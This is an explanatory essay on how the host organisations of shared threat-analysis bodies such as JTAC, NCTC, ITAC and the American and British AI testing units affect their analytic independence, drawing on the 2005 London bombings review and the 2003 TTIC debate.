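# Where shared threat-analysis bodies are housed, and how the host affects their independence

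## What shared threat-analysis bodies are and what makes them independent

A shared threat-analysis body is a unit that several organisations staff or supply to produce common assessments of a threat. Governments set one up when no single agency has enough information to judge a threat alone. A state's information about a terrorist group, for example, may be spread across police files, phone intercepts, border records and reports from an informant abroad, and the organisations that hold it work under different laws and use different computer systems.

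Most of the existing bodies deal with terrorism, and several date from the years after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Britain opened its Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre (JTAC) in June 2003. In the United States, the commission that investigated the attacks found information sharing across the government inefficient and insufficient, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Counterterrorism Center (NCTC)* (2018). President George W. Bush established the NCTC a month after the commission reported. Slick (2015), in *The Intelligence Studies Essay*, described a similar path in cyber security, where support for a joint American centre grew after agencies failed to agree promptly on who had sponsored an attack on Sony Pictures.

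Assessing threats from frontier AI models, which are general-purpose models at or near the most capable level of their time, also requires knowledge held by different groups. The companies that build these models know the most about how they behave, weapons scientists know which capabilities would help an attacker, and intelligence services know who might want to use them. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department, tests such models for the government. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which describes the unit under its newest name, lists the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies among the bodies the unit must coordinate with.

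Every joint body has a host organisation, or host, which gives it a legal, administrative or physical home. Its reporting line runs to the person or office its head answers to, usually within the host. Many of its staff are secondees (Americans call them detailees), who are on loan from another organisation and normally return to it. It usually produces all-source analysis, which combines every kind of information available, secret and open.

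Analytic independence is the ability to reach and state a judgement without anyone altering it to suit the host, a member organisation or a political leader. Analysts can still be independent if they take advice, accept factual corrections or change their minds after debating the host's experts, as long as any change they make is because of the evidence.

### How a host can influence the analysis

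The power to appoint and dismiss the head is the most visible means of influence, since the head settles most disputes over wording. Bush's order of August 2004 let the Director of Central Intelligence, who also ran the CIA, choose NCTC's director with the President's approval. Within months, Congress gave the appointment to the President, subject to Senate confirmation. Slick, a former White House intelligence official, thought the smaller cyber centre needed no presidential appointee. He wanted the Director of National Intelligence (DNI), who oversees the American intelligence agencies, to hire and fire its head, because this would strengthen the DNI's leadership. A host can therefore see this power as ordinary good management even when people inside the centre see it as a threat to their independence.

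Staffing also affects independence, though less visibly. The host directs a secondee's daily work, but the home organisation usually decides on the next promotion and can recall the person. NCTC's predecessor, the Terrorist Threat Integration Center, had to compete with the CIA and the FBI for experienced analysts, and Slick records that by 2006 the press was describing an open "food fight" between the CIA and NCTC over the division of work and the allocation of skilled people. Hosts can also send secondees home. In June 2026 the DNI's office placed a senior official on leave during a wider effort to shrink the office, and DiMolfetta (2026), in *Director of National Intelligence office cuts reach key coordination function*, reported that intelligence personnel on loan there were believed to have returned to their own agencies.

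A small budget limits the scale of a body's work and can make it dependent on other agencies, even if no one interferes with its analysis. The early plans for the American cyber centre provided $35 million and 50 staff, while the Congressional Research Service counted roughly 1,000 people at NCTC in 2018. Slick expected such a small centre to rely heavily, at least at first, on the existing agencies for information, analysts and technical support.

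Access to information may matter as much. John Brennan, who directed NCTC's predecessor, recalled the work it took to acquire data, which eventually reached his staff on 26 different government networks. A host that runs its own informants or intercepts communications can share its files with the joint body or withhold them. Every member organisation can do the same, so an incomplete assessment does not prove that the host interfered.

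A body's priorities determine which questions its analysts answer. When the White House was planning NCTC's predecessor, the CIA insisted that the words "intelligence" and "analysis" stay out of its name, and the new centre received only the narrow task of consolidating information and integrating threat reports. NIST has CAISI focus on "demonstrable risks" and gives cyber attack, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. This focus is a defensible use of limited staff time, but it gives low priority to any danger that nobody can yet demonstrate.

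Independence also depends on who can edit a judgement and who can approve or refuse the finished version. In Canada, the Integrated Threat Assessment Centre (ITAC) is housed in the headquarters of the Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS), the domestic intelligence agency. ITAC sets the threat levels for Canadian interests abroad itself, but it only recommends the national terrorism threat level, which the Director of CSIS approves. This approval matters because a rise to "high" automatically starts the federal plan for responding to terrorism.

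Release authority is the power to decide who may see an assessment and whether it is published. It can belong to someone other than whoever approves the judgement. In Canada, for example, the public safety department, not CSIS, tells the public when the national threat level changes. In American law, the U.S. Code's *National Counterterrorism Center* requires NCTC's director to send terrorism analysis to the President, named cabinet members and the relevant committees of Congress. A centre that can send its work to the legislature has readers its host did not choose. Under the same provisions, the DNI approves what goes to foreign governments.

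### Independence in law and in practice, politicisation and the house view

A shared threat-analysis body's legal independence depends on the rules in its statute or charter: who appoints the head, how long the head serves, whom the head answers to, and whether anyone may tell the analysts what to conclude. Its independence in practice depends on what happens when it reaches an unwelcome judgement. A body with strong legal protections can still give way to pressure, and one with few can still keep to its judgements.

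On paper ITAC belongs to its host, CSIS. It works under the CSIS Act, and the Director of CSIS has administrative and legal responsibility for it. An early head of the centre nevertheless told the magazine Vanguard, in *Integrating terrorism intelligence resources*, that no single department or agency "owned" it. He said that the centre also reported to the Prime Minister's national security adviser and that other agencies helped set its direction. He had an obvious interest in saying so, and he described the arrangements without citing a dispute that had tested them. The National Counterterrorism Center (NCTC), by contrast, has a legal safeguard that was not fully met in practice in September 2026. Its statute requires a Senate-confirmed director who holds no other post in the executive branch, but it was then working under an acting director, Joseph Weirsky. The Senate intelligence committee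 scheduled a hearing on his nomination to the permanent post for 18 November, according to Legis1's *Counterterrorism Chief Nominee To Be Vetted In Senate Hearing* (2026).

Evidence of whether a body is independent in practice is hard to collect. When its analysts agree with the host, they may have yielded to it or reached the same conclusion from the same facts. A published judgement that embarrassed the host is better evidence of independence than any number that suited it.

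Analysis may be distorted by politicisation, which means shaping it to fit what policymakers want, either under pressure or in anticipation of their wishes. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, alleged a case of direct pressure in *Statement of Intelligence Vice Chairman Warner on Confirmation of Joe Kent*. He accused Kent, who went on to lead NCTC, of having tried as chief of staff to the DNI to alter intelligence assessments to match a narrative that President Trump was promoting. The accusation comes from a political opponent and was made over a confirmation vote, so it illustrates the kind of conduct the term covers but does not settle what happened. Anticipation is even harder to establish, because when an analyst softens a sentence to avoid trouble, there is no order for an investigator to find.

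A house view is the host's settled opinion or professional habit, and it can shape analysis without any political pressure. An investigative service works on named suspects and may give little weight to a danger that has no suspect attached, while a standards agency is used to measurement and may distrust a forecast it cannot test. People absorb such habits from their colleagues and usually regard them as good judgement. A change of government offers a rough way to tell a house view from politicisation, because politicised analysis is likely to shift with the new leaders' wishes while a house view is likely to persist. Distance from ministers may protect analysts from politicisation, but it does nothing about a house view if they still share offices, training and a promotion board with the host.

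### One invented assessment, from request to release

Suppose a country houses a joint centre of forty analysts inside its domestic intelligence service. In March the energy ministry asks the centre whether a criminal gang could use a new frontier AI model to black out a city within twelve months.

The request goes to a weekly meeting, chaired by the service's deputy director, that ranks the centre's work. Six other requests are waiting, two of them from the service's own investigators. The deputy can rank the ministry's question last, or accept it in a narrower form than the ministry asked, covering only whether any gang now under investigation has tried to use the model against the grid. The narrower question probably has a short and reassuring answer.

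In April the head of the centre picks a permanent officer of the service to write the first draft, with help from a signals intelligence secondee and an engineer on loan from the electricity regulator. The service could have pressed for a different lead author, and its managers write the performance reports of all three. The regulator can recall its engineer if the work takes too long.

The team then asks for evidence. The company that built the model supplies its own test results, and a government laboratory reports that the model completed six of the ten stages of a simulated attack on grid controls. The service also has an informant who says that one gang has been trying to buy access to the model, but his handlers fear that sharing his report more widely would expose him. If they withhold it, the team will write an honest assessment without knowing about the gang, and readers will have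 no way of knowing that evidence is missing.

The May draft rates a successful attack "likely", which on the centre's scale means 55 to 75 per cent. The lead author, who has spent fifteen years on cases with named suspects, finds the forecast speculative and lowers it to a "realistic possibility", 40 to 50 per cent. Nobody has told him to do this; the house view has shaped his judgement. The engineer disagrees and asks for a footnote recording her higher estimate. The head of the centre can grant or refuse the request, and the service can pressure the head to do either.

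In June the text reaches the service's director for approval. The government plans to announce a partnership with the same AI company in July, and a minister's adviser has called to ask whether the paper could wait. The director can approve the text, order more work that will take until August, or delete the sentence that names the model. Delaying the paper or deleting the sentence because the adviser asked would be politicisation. It would also be politicisation if the adviser had never called and the director had acted on a guess about what the minister would prefer.

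After the paper is approved, the director still decides who reads it. The director classifies it as secret and sends it to the energy ministry. The companies that run the grid would have to change their control systems, but they never see the paper because few of their engineers hold security clearances. A two-page unclassified version exists in draft, and the director also decides whether to release it.

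Some ways a host can influence an analysis are harder to detect than others. If the director deletes a sentence from a draft, an inspector can find the change by comparing the draft with the final text. But there is no earlier version to compare if someone narrowed the question before drafting began, or if an informant's report never reached the team. A search for altered documents would therefore tend to understate the host's influence.

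### Eight bodies compared

The table lists eight existing bodies, of which six deal wholly or partly with terrorism and two with AI. The two AI bodies, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute, fit the definition less neatly than the rest. They rely mainly on their own technical staff, but count as shared because companies and other agencies supply models, information and expertise. For example, NIST (2024) described a taskforce, TRAINS, that brings in national security and AI specialists from across the American government.

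| Body | Host | Reporting line | Main source of staff | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre (JTAC), UK | MI5, the domestic intelligence service | Director General of MI5 | Representatives of 16 departments and agencies | Operating since June 2003 |
| National Counterterrorism Center (NCTC), US | Office of the Director of National Intelligence | DNI on budget and analysis; President on planning joint operations | Permanent staff, detailees and contractors | Operating in September 2026 under an acting director |
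| Integrated Threat Assessment Centre (ITAC), Canada | CSIS | Director of CSIS | Permanent employees; secondees from federal, provincial and municipal bodies | Operating in June 2026 |
| National Threat Assessment Centre, Australia | Australian Security Intelligence Organisation (ASIO) | Director-General of Security, who heads ASIO | ASIO officers and secondees | Operating in 2025 |
| Coordination Unit for Threat Analysis (CUTA), Belgium | None; a separate body under its own law | Ministers of justice and the interior, jointly | Its own analysts; secondees from police, intelligence and other services | Operating in 2025 |
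| Joint Intelligence Committee, UK | Cabinet Office | Through the Cabinet Secretary to the Prime Minister | Agency heads and senior officials as members; Cabinet Office analysts as drafters | Operating in 2025 |
| CAISI, US | NIST, in the Commerce Department | Through NIST to the Secretary of Commerce | Its own technical staff, with help from other agencies | Operating in November 2026 as CAISSI |
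| AI Security Institute, UK | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | The department's ministers | Technical recruits from industry and universities; civil servants | Operating in September 2026 |

These bodies change names more often than they change hosts. The Canadian centre was called the Integrated Terrorism Assessment Centre for most of its first twenty years. It returned to its original name in 2024, and by then its work had expanded to foreign interference and threats against public officials. CAISI began as the AI Safety Institute, which was already part of NIST, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025). It was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence after President Trump signed an executive order on 29 September 2026 directing agencies to replace "artificial intelligence"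 with "Super Intelligence", as Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026) explains.

Bodies with the same kind of host can have different powers. JTAC and ITAC both sit in the headquarters of a domestic intelligence service, and the head of each answers to that service's chief. But JTAC sets threat levels itself, according to MI5's *Introduction to Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre (JTAC)*, while ITAC needs the approval of the Director of CSIS for the national threat level. JTAC also has an oversight board, chaired by the Cabinet Office. MI5 has used much of the same design for a second joint unit, which covers espionage and other hostile acts by foreign states. According to MI5's *Joint State Threats Assessment Team*, this unit is also within the service, has a governance board of senior officials from other organisations, and ultimately answers to the Director General.

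### Where such a body should sit

People who favor housing a joint body in an intelligence agency argue that it would have better access to intelligence there. The agency already has the secret reporting, secure buildings and officers who can explain how far to trust a source, and agencies share secrets most readily with people whose job is to handle them.

Others would house the body in the department that has to act on its warnings, such as a ministry responsible for borders, infrastructure or technology. Officials there know which decisions are pending and what they would need to learn, and by when, to change them, and a warning has little value if it never reaches anyone who can respond.

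Advocates of a central office, such as a cabinet office or the DNI's staff, reply that agencies and departments have cases, budgets and programmes to defend. They argue that an office above them has fewer to defend, can press reluctant members to share information, and can present an agreed judgement to the head of government.

Closeness to political leaders worries those who favour a separate body with its own statute, budget and authority to release its analysis. If no host can edit the analysis, delay it or send the analysts home, readers have more reason to trust a judgement that suits the government.

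Sceptics doubt that the choice of host matters much. They think the effects others attribute to the host come from the rules on staff, access and publication, and that a government can write good or bad rules for a body wherever it sits. If they are right, moving a centre to a new host without changing those rules should have little effect on what it writes.

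## The case for a host that is an intelligence agency

Supporters of this arrangement start from the fact that incoming intelligence varies in quality. Eliza Manningham-Buller, who headed MI5 at the time of the 2005 London bombings, said that "some is gold, some dross" and that all of it needs checking and interpretation. The Intelligence and Security Committee, the parliamentarians who oversee Britain's intelligence agencies, quoted her in its *Report into the London Terrorist Attacks on 7 July 2005* (2006). The committee also reported that JTAC received about 1,000 pieces of intelligence a week.

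To judge which intelligence matters, an analyst needs to know more than a written report contains. If an informant says that a man is buying chemicals, the analyst will ask whether the informant saw the purchase himself, whether his earlier reports proved right, and whether a surveillance team has since watched the man. Investigators and agent handlers can answer within minutes if the analyst works down the corridor and holds the same clearances. An analyst in another ministry would have to send a written question, and the reply might omit the most useful details to protect the source. JTAC works especially closely with the MI5 branch that manages terrorist investigations in Britain, and MI5 says this closeness enables the centre to judge the threat there.

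An agency also has secure buildings, vetted staff and protected networks, which a new body might spend years acquiring. JTAC needs them because its full reports describe terrorist groups and intelligence sources in detail. It sends those reports to a small readership and a less detailed summary to a wider one. But a secure host cannot protect a report once it has been sent out. JTAC's threat report of May 2005 was leaked to the New York Times.

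Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, also argued from professional experience in a speech on 13 October 2026, quoted at length in Rediff's *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head* (2026). He said that in 30 years at the service he had received reports of "untold thousands of threats" and had learned to assess soberly how credible and urgent they were. He was announcing the AI Threat Assessment Centre (AITAC), a new joint unit inside MI5 meant to "separate the bluster from the realities". *MI5 opens an AI threat centre* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the unit's expertise comes from three other bodies: the National Cyber Security Centre, the AI Security Institute and the National Crime Agency. McCallum said it would give the government "a single version of the truth" where departments might otherwise offer competing views. UA.News' *MI5 establishes AI threat assessment center in the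 UK* notes that the government will still decide how to respond.

McCallum's experience is mostly of human plotters. An officer who has spent decades judging whether people mean to carry out their threats will have learned little about whether a model could help them design a pathogen. McCallum said in the speech that there is no historical experience of facing an actor smarter than people. MI5 therefore has to get much of the technical knowledge from outside, and AITAC's value will depend partly on what happens when an outside expert disagrees with an officer of the host. A single version of the truth also has a drawback, because ministers who receive one agreed assessment will not see the disagreements behind it unless its authors record them.

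### How JTAC works inside MI5

JTAC has a much longer record than AITAC. The government created it in 2003 in response to the growing terrorist threat and placed it in Thames House, MI5's headquarters in London. It pools expertise from the police and from 16 departments and agencies.

MI5 calls JTAC a "self-standing organisation", but JTAC's head answers to MI5's Director General, who reports on the centre's activities to the Joint Intelligence Committee in the Cabinet Office. If JTAC's head had a dispute with MI5, the committee's regular account of JTAC's work would still come from MI5.

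The oversight board, which the Cabinet Office chairs, monitors how effectively JTAC deals with departments and makes sure that they get suitable analysis and information. A department can therefore complain about a late or unhelpful report without going through the Director General. MI5's description of the board does not mention any power to review JTAC's judgements.

### Setting a threat level without ministers

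JTAC's best-known product is the national terrorism threat level. To set it, analysts start with communications intercepted by GCHQ, reports from MI6's agents abroad, material from foreign services, and surveillance by MI5 and the police. They then weigh the four factors listed in MI5's *Threat Levels*, which are the available intelligence, the terrorists' capability, their intentions and the likely timescale. They also look at past attacks and at events in other countries, because they rarely have reliable information about a specific plot.

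The analysts match their judgement to one of five levels: low, moderate, substantial, severe or critical. "Substantial" means that an attack is likely and "severe" that it is highly likely. JTAC then sets the level. As Home Secretary, Patel (2021) told Parliament in *Security Update* that JTAC does so independently of ministers, keeps the level under constant review and formally reviews it every six months.

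Ministers can announce the threat level and decide how the government will respond. On 30 April 2026, in the week of an antisemitic stabbing in north London, JTAC raised the level from substantial to severe. According to the Home Office's *Threat level increase following antisemitic terror attack* (2026), the increase reflected both the stabbing and a threat from Islamist and extreme right-wing terrorism that had been rising for some time. The government responded with another £25 million to protect Jewish communities. Police forces and the operators of important infrastructure use the level when they choose their own security measures, but a new level does not oblige anyone to act.

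These assurances of independence come from the government, so JTAC's behaviour is better evidence. A host that wanted a larger budget, or a minister who feared blame for the next attack, would have reason to keep the threat level high. Yet JTAC lowered it in November 2019, February 2021 and February 2022. Patel (2022) told Parliament in *Security Update* that the last reduction came only months after two attacks. This record makes constant upward pressure unlikely, though it does not rule out influence on a particular decision.

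### The threat level before the London bombings

JTAC made its most controversial reduction of the national threat level on 26 May 2005, six weeks before four suicide bombers killed 52 people on London's transport system. It had raised the level to "severe general", the third highest of the seven levels then in use, in November 2003 after credible intelligence of a plot, which the authorities disrupted.

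By November 2004 JTAC's analysts knew of no credible current plot. They kept the threat level at "severe general" then and at the next quarterly review, in February 2005, because they thought some of the extremists under investigation were probably planning attacks. By May investigators had followed up the worrying leads and discounted them. JTAC concluded it could no longer justify "severe general" and lowered the level one step to "substantial", but cautioned in its report that an attack "might well be mounted" without warning.

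The Intelligence and Security Committee examined that report and JTAC's quarterly assessments of the Islamist threat since 2003. It also questioned the head of JTAC, the Director General of MI5 and the Home Secretary. It found the reduction "not unreasonable" on the intelligence available. The committee thought even "substantial" was perhaps too high under the official definitions, because those definitions referred to terrorists with both the capability and the current intent to attack, and JTAC knew of no such group.

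The committee also thought the reduction was unlikely to have affected the chances of preventing the bombings. Security on the London Underground depended on a separate level for land transport, which stayed at "substantial" throughout. Transport security officials did not tell the industry that the national level had changed, and the Metropolitan Police said the change had made no material difference to its counter-terrorism deployments. The committee therefore questioned how useful a system was if a level could change with little or no practical effect.

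It was more critical of how JTAC described the limits of its knowledge. After the Butler Review of intelligence on Iraqi weapons, the Joint Intelligence Committee's papers for ministers began to include a box setting out the limits of the committee's knowledge. JTAC's papers had no such box until September 2005. Its May 2005 report on rail and underground networks stated on the front page that there was "no suggestion of a current tangible threat", but did not explicitly caution that terrorists might be planning an attack undetected.

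The committee neither blamed nor cleared the host arrangement. Its conclusions do not discuss where JTAC sits, and the only reference to the matter is in the list of witnesses, where the head of JTAC appears under MI5.

JTAC raised the level to critical after the bombings. The level came down again on 21 July, a few hours before a second group of bombers tried and failed to attack London, according to The Independent's *Level of terrorist threat is lowered*. Twice in two months, a reduction preceded an attack the authorities had no specific warning of. Charles Clarke, the Home Secretary, told the committee that it was hard to build a system that prompts action on intelligence the government does not have.

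### The Northern Ireland threat level passes to JTAC

For years MI5 also set threat levels in its own name. It took charge of national security work in Northern Ireland in 2007 and judged the threat from Northern Ireland-related terrorism both there and in Great Britain. In March 2018, for example, MI5 lowered the level for Great Britain (MI5, *Threat level to GB from Northern Ireland-related terrorism lowered to MODERATE*, 2018).

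These judgements moved to JTAC in two steps. In July 2019 the Home Secretary announced that JTAC had taken a larger role in assessing all forms of terrorism, regardless of ideology (Javid, 2019). The change followed a recommendation of the operational improvement review, which MI5 and the police had carried out after the 2017 attacks. The national threat level now included Northern Ireland-related terrorism in Great Britain, but MI5 continued to set a separate level for Northern Ireland itself.

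| Threat | Who set the level in March 2018 | From July 2019 | By February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| International terrorism | JTAC | JTAC, within the national level | JTAC, within the national level |
| Northern Ireland-related terrorism in Great Britain | MI5 | JTAC, within the national level | JTAC, within the national level |
| Northern Ireland-related terrorism in Northern Ireland | MI5 | MI5 | JTAC |

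The second step came between April 2024 and February 2026. On 6 March 2024, the Northern Ireland Secretary told Parliament that MI5 had lowered the threat level from severe to substantial, and that it made such decisions independently of ministers (Heaton-Harris, 2024, *Northern Ireland-related Terrorism Threat Level*). An April 2024 copy of MI5's *Threats and Advice* page still lists MI5 as the body that sets the level. By mid-February 2026, the police advice site ProtectUK listed JTAC instead, as does an April 2026 copy of the MI5 page.

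No official announcement of the date or the reason has come to light. The most likely explanation is that the government was finishing the move it began in 2019 to have one body assess every kind of terrorism, with Northern Ireland the remaining exception. The change attracted little notice. Jonny Byrne, who reviews relations between MI5 and the Northern Ireland police, listed past changes in the threat level in his summary for 2025 but did not mention a change in who sets it (Benn, 2026, *Independent Reviewer for National Security Arrangements*). He also complained in the summary that Northern Ireland's politicians rarely discuss national security.

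The transfer gives some support to the case for agency hosts, since MI5 no longer makes alone a judgement it had made for years. But JTAC works in MI5's headquarters and its head answers to MI5's Director General, so the judgement has not moved far. JTAC has also not yet made a decision that would show whether it judges Northern Ireland differently from MI5. ProtectUK's *Terrorism threat levels* (2026) lists the level in May 2026 as substantial, which is what MI5 had last changed it to. A change might make little practical difference. The Northern Ireland police told a parliamentary committee in December 2025 that their operational response is the same at severe as at substantial.

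### Canada and Australia

Canada gives the host more control over the national threat level than Britain does, because the Director of CSIS must approve the level that ITAC recommends. If the Director rejected a recommendation, the public would learn the approved level but might never hear of the disagreement.

In Australia, the head of ASIO, which hosts the National Threat Assessment Centre, also presents the centre's work to the public. Mike Burgess, as Director-General of Security, announced changes to the national threat level in November 2022 and August 2024. In Britain, ministers usually make these announcements.

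The British and Canadian centres have similar access to their hosts' files and investigators, so this access does not depend on giving the host final approval. A government could accept all of supporters' arguments about raw intelligence and quick answers and still remove the agency chief's power of approval. If Canada did so, it would have to decide who else should be accountable for a judgement that can trigger the federal plan for responding to terrorism.

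### The host's caseload and the joint view

Critics of agency hosts worry that the joint body's view of the threat will come to reflect the host's investigative priorities. An investigative service ranks its leads by urgency and sets aside the less urgent ones, and analysts who work beside its investigators may come to equate the threat with the open cases. A danger that the service is not investigating produces few reports, and the analysts may take the lack of reports as a sign that the danger is low.

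JTAC lowered the threat level in May 2005 largely because the worrying leads had come to nothing, but MI5 was able to pursue only some of its leads. By July 2005 it had about 800 primary targets and could cover only a portion of them. Two of that month's London bombers, Mohammed Siddeque Khan and Shazad Tanweer, had already appeared at the edges of other operations, but MI5 had not identified them and had set them aside for more pressing cases.

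Other facts in the committee's report weaken the case against the host. Analysts housed elsewhere would have read the same intelligence, with the same gaps. A government review had set the definitions that tied each threat level to what was known about terrorists' capability and intent, and JTAC kept the level higher than a strict reading of them required. The parliamentary committee also criticised the Joint Intelligence Committee, housed in the Cabinet Office, which had judged in March 2005 that suicide attacks would not become the norm in Europe. It feared that this judgement might have made the authorities less alert, though Manningham-Buller still thought it reasonable after the bombings. The episode shows how an agency's caseload could shape a joint assessment, but it does not show that JTAC would have done better under another host.

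Defenders reply that mixed staffing and outside oversight limit the influence of the host's habits. A police secondee may know about a local group that MI5 has never investigated, and an official from the transport department can object when a report would mislead the people who run the railways. Mixed staffing works only if the secondees know or believe something different from the host, and in 2005 many of them probably did not. The Metropolitan Police's head of specialist operations told the committee that his officers had been "working off a script" about radicalisation which the July attacks had discredited. The committee found that the whole counter-terrorism community had failed to fully understand the home-grown threat, so adding more of its members to JTAC would not have corrected the misunderstanding.

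Oversight has a better record, although the clearest example came after the event. The Intelligence and Security Committee read JTAC's secret assessments, compared them with what had happened and published its criticisms, with redactions for security. It also recommended that every threat-level report state the limits of the intelligence, which addressed a fault in JTAC's work regardless of which body housed it.

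MI5's other joint unit, the Joint State Threats Assessment Team, relies on similar checks. Since June 2017, its officers from a wide range of departments have assessed dangers including assassination, interference in democracy and threats to economic security. Its governance board includes both policy departments and intelligence agencies, but MI5 does not say what happens if members dispute an assessment. Members may also have their own interests. A department that wants foreign investment, for example, has reason to resist a warning about an investor.

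## The case for a host that must act on the warnings

In 2002 Congress gave the new Department of Homeland Security (DHS) the job of combining American terrorism intelligence, which the department would also have to act on. The Homeland Security Act created DHS to guard the country's borders, protect its infrastructure and respond to attacks. Its Directorate for Information Analysis and Infrastructure Protection was to receive intelligence and police information from every level of government and use it to identify terrorist threats.

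About two months after signing the Act, President Bush announced another body with much the same task, the Terrorist Threat Integration Center (TTIC), which NCTC later replaced. TTIC would answer to the Director of Central Intelligence, George Tenet, who also ran the CIA. The announcement started a dispute that lasted into the second half of 2004. Both sides set out their arguments in the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *Consolidating Intelligence Analysis* (2003), the record of two hearings in February 2003.

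The administration and the committee had already disagreed while Congress was writing the Act. Senator Joseph Lieberman, the committee's senior Democrat, recalled that the administration first wanted DHS to analyse intelligence mainly to protect critical infrastructure. The committee wanted a centre for all terrorism intelligence, and the final law gave the department a broad analytic role. After investigating the 11 September attacks, the House and Senate intelligence committees urged the government to use that law to build the centre inside DHS.

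TTIC had no statute of its own. The administration believed that the President could create it on his own authority as a joint venture, with member agencies lending analysts and continuing to pay them. Its director did not need Senate approval. Senator Richard Shelby, who had helped draft the Act's intelligence provisions, pointed out that Congress could still restructure the centre by law, but Congress did not do so before TTIC opened on 1 May 2003.

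### The case for Homeland Security

The committee's chairman, Senator Susan Collins, opened the first hearing by describing a failure that shows why many people wanted the analysts closer to the border. In January 2000 the CIA learned that al-Qaeda operatives were meeting in Malaysia and that one of them, Khalid al-Midhar, had an American visa. It did not put him on the terrorist watch list, and he entered the United States two weeks later. He obtained another visa in June 2001. By the time the CIA listed him that August, he was back in the country, and within weeks he took part in the September 11 attacks.

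James Steinberg, a former deputy national security adviser to President Clinton, made the fullest case for DHS. He argued that the government could set its priorities only by comparing what terrorists might do with what they could damage. A vague report about chemical plants, for example, becomes more urgent if engineers in the same department have just found that several plants are poorly guarded. Those engineers can also tell the intelligence agencies what to look for next. Steinberg thought the CIA's existing Counterterrorist Center had disappointed partly because its analysts did not understand what people in the field needed from them.

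Steinberg's other main argument was that if someone else controlled the analysis, the Secretary of Homeland Security would be accountable for homeland security with "no authority to assure it". Tenet also had to follow weapons programmes and political turmoil abroad, whereas the Secretary could think only about protecting the country. Steinberg still wanted the Director of Central Intelligence to keep general oversight of the centre, the kind the Director had over the State Department's intelligence bureau, to help protect the independence of the centre's analysis.

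DHS also had a legal duty to work with state and local officials, who often see suspicious behaviour first. Collins described how police in Portland, Maine, detained a foreign tourist for photographing oil tanks on the waterfront, then struggled to find out from the FBI whether he was on a watch list. The CIA had no comparable links with local police. Government Executive's *Homeland Security cedes intelligence role* quotes Gregory Treverton, an analyst at the research organisation RAND, as saying that a centre at CIA headquarters would "not be in a good position to reach out".

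TTIC also raised a constitutional worry, because it would bring information about people inside the United States under the supervision of the CIA's head. Congress had barred the CIA from police work and internal security because it feared creating a secret police. This was one of the weaker arguments for DHS, since TTIC would not collect information itself. Jeffrey Smith, a former general counsel of the CIA, saw no unique legal or privacy problem in giving Tenet the analysis, but he wanted clear limits and thought that the FBI alone should deal with purely domestic groups such as right-wing militias.

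Lieberman put many of these arguments to Bush in a letter on 29 April 2003, two days before TTIC opened. He was the only signatory, and was then seeking the Democratic nomination to run against Bush. He objected to the centre's "location, composition, and control". He wrote that the CIA's rivalry with the FBI would limit what the centre received, and that the plan included no one from state and local governments or private companies. He also complained that the centre would not be accountable to the Secretary of Homeland Security.

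Lieberman claimed that the Homeland Security Act required the government to put the centre in DHS. The Act listed 19 responsibilities for the head of the department's intelligence directorate, which supported his view of what Congress had intended. But giving a task to one department does not necessarily stop a president from giving similar tasks to others. Levin, another Democrat on the committee, thought the law was unclear about who had the main responsibility for analysing foreign intelligence.

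### The administration's answer

Winston Wiley, a senior CIA official who worked directly for Tenet, presented the plan in *Consolidating Intelligence Analysis* (2003) on behalf of the agencies that had designed TTIC. Under the plan, analysts from DHS, the FBI, the CIA and the Defense Department would work together with access to everything from raw reports to finished assessments. DHS would then compare their conclusions with its own knowledge of weak points and decide what to protect.

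Wiley told the senators that the intelligence agencies had most of the people experienced in assessing foreign intelligence. He thought asking DHS to do this work on top of its vulnerability studies was "asking it to do more than it needs to". His division of labour would give the department much of what Steinberg wanted, because its own analysts would work at the centre. But the Secretary could not direct all of the centre's work or decide which questions it took up first.

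Warren Rudman, a former senator who had chaired the President's intelligence advisory board, doubted that the CIA and the FBI would pay much attention to analysts who were "not part of their own team", even if the law required them to. He was criticising a proposal for a separate agency, but DHS would have faced the same problem. In the al-Midhar case, analysts at the border could have helped only if the CIA had sent them his name.

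In *Consolidating Intelligence Analysis*, Pasquale D'Amuro (2003), the FBI's head of counterterrorism, testified that analysts work best in constant contact with investigators, and used this argument to support plans to put TTIC in the same building as the counterterrorism staffs of the FBI and the CIA. Supporters of JTAC's position inside MI5 make the same argument. D'Amuro also assured the committee that TTIC would not change the FBI's mission, priorities or operations. This helps explain why the agencies could accept the plan, since none of them had to give up its existing role.

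It also left senators unsure who would be responsible if the analysis failed. Levin said the CIA's Counterterrorist Center already received 17,000 pieces of intelligence a week and had almost 300 analysts. He asked whether that center would keep the main responsibility for analysing foreign intelligence. Gordon England, the deputy secretary of DHS, said it would, and that the FBI would do the same for domestic intelligence. Wiley then said TTIC should eventually take over some of this work from both.

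Levin replied that this was different from what he had just heard, and he and Collins asked for a written explanation. Wiley's written answer described TTIC's own work but deferred to the FBI, the CIA and DHS for a full account of theirs. Levin said he cared less about where the centre was housed than about making its responsibility clear.

### Reporting to Tenet without reporting to the CIA

Lieberman wanted to put Tom Ridge, the Secretary of Homeland Security, in charge of TTIC, but Ridge defended TTIC when he answered Lieberman's letter on 1 July 2003. He wrote that the CIA did not control TTIC and that TTIC did not answer to the CIA's director. It reported to the Director of Central Intelligence in his role as head of the whole intelligence community, which included parts of DHS and the FBI.

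Ridge's distinction had a basis in law. Tenet held two offices, as leader of all the intelligence agencies and as head of the CIA. Smith explained that the ban on internal security functions applied to Tenet "in his capacity as head of the CIA". Smith thought this wording suggested that Congress expected Tenet to have some role in domestic intelligence when he acted for all the agencies.

The distinction also affected how TTIC would work. The CIA's Counterterrorist Center reported to Tenet through the agency's operations directorate, but TTIC's director would report to him directly. Tenet would appoint the director after consulting the Attorney General, the FBI Director, and the secretaries of defence and homeland security. The director and principal deputy would always come from different agencies. The director would also have the final say over TTIC's reports, as Wiley confirmed, so an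 official lower down in the CIA could not lawfully overrule him.

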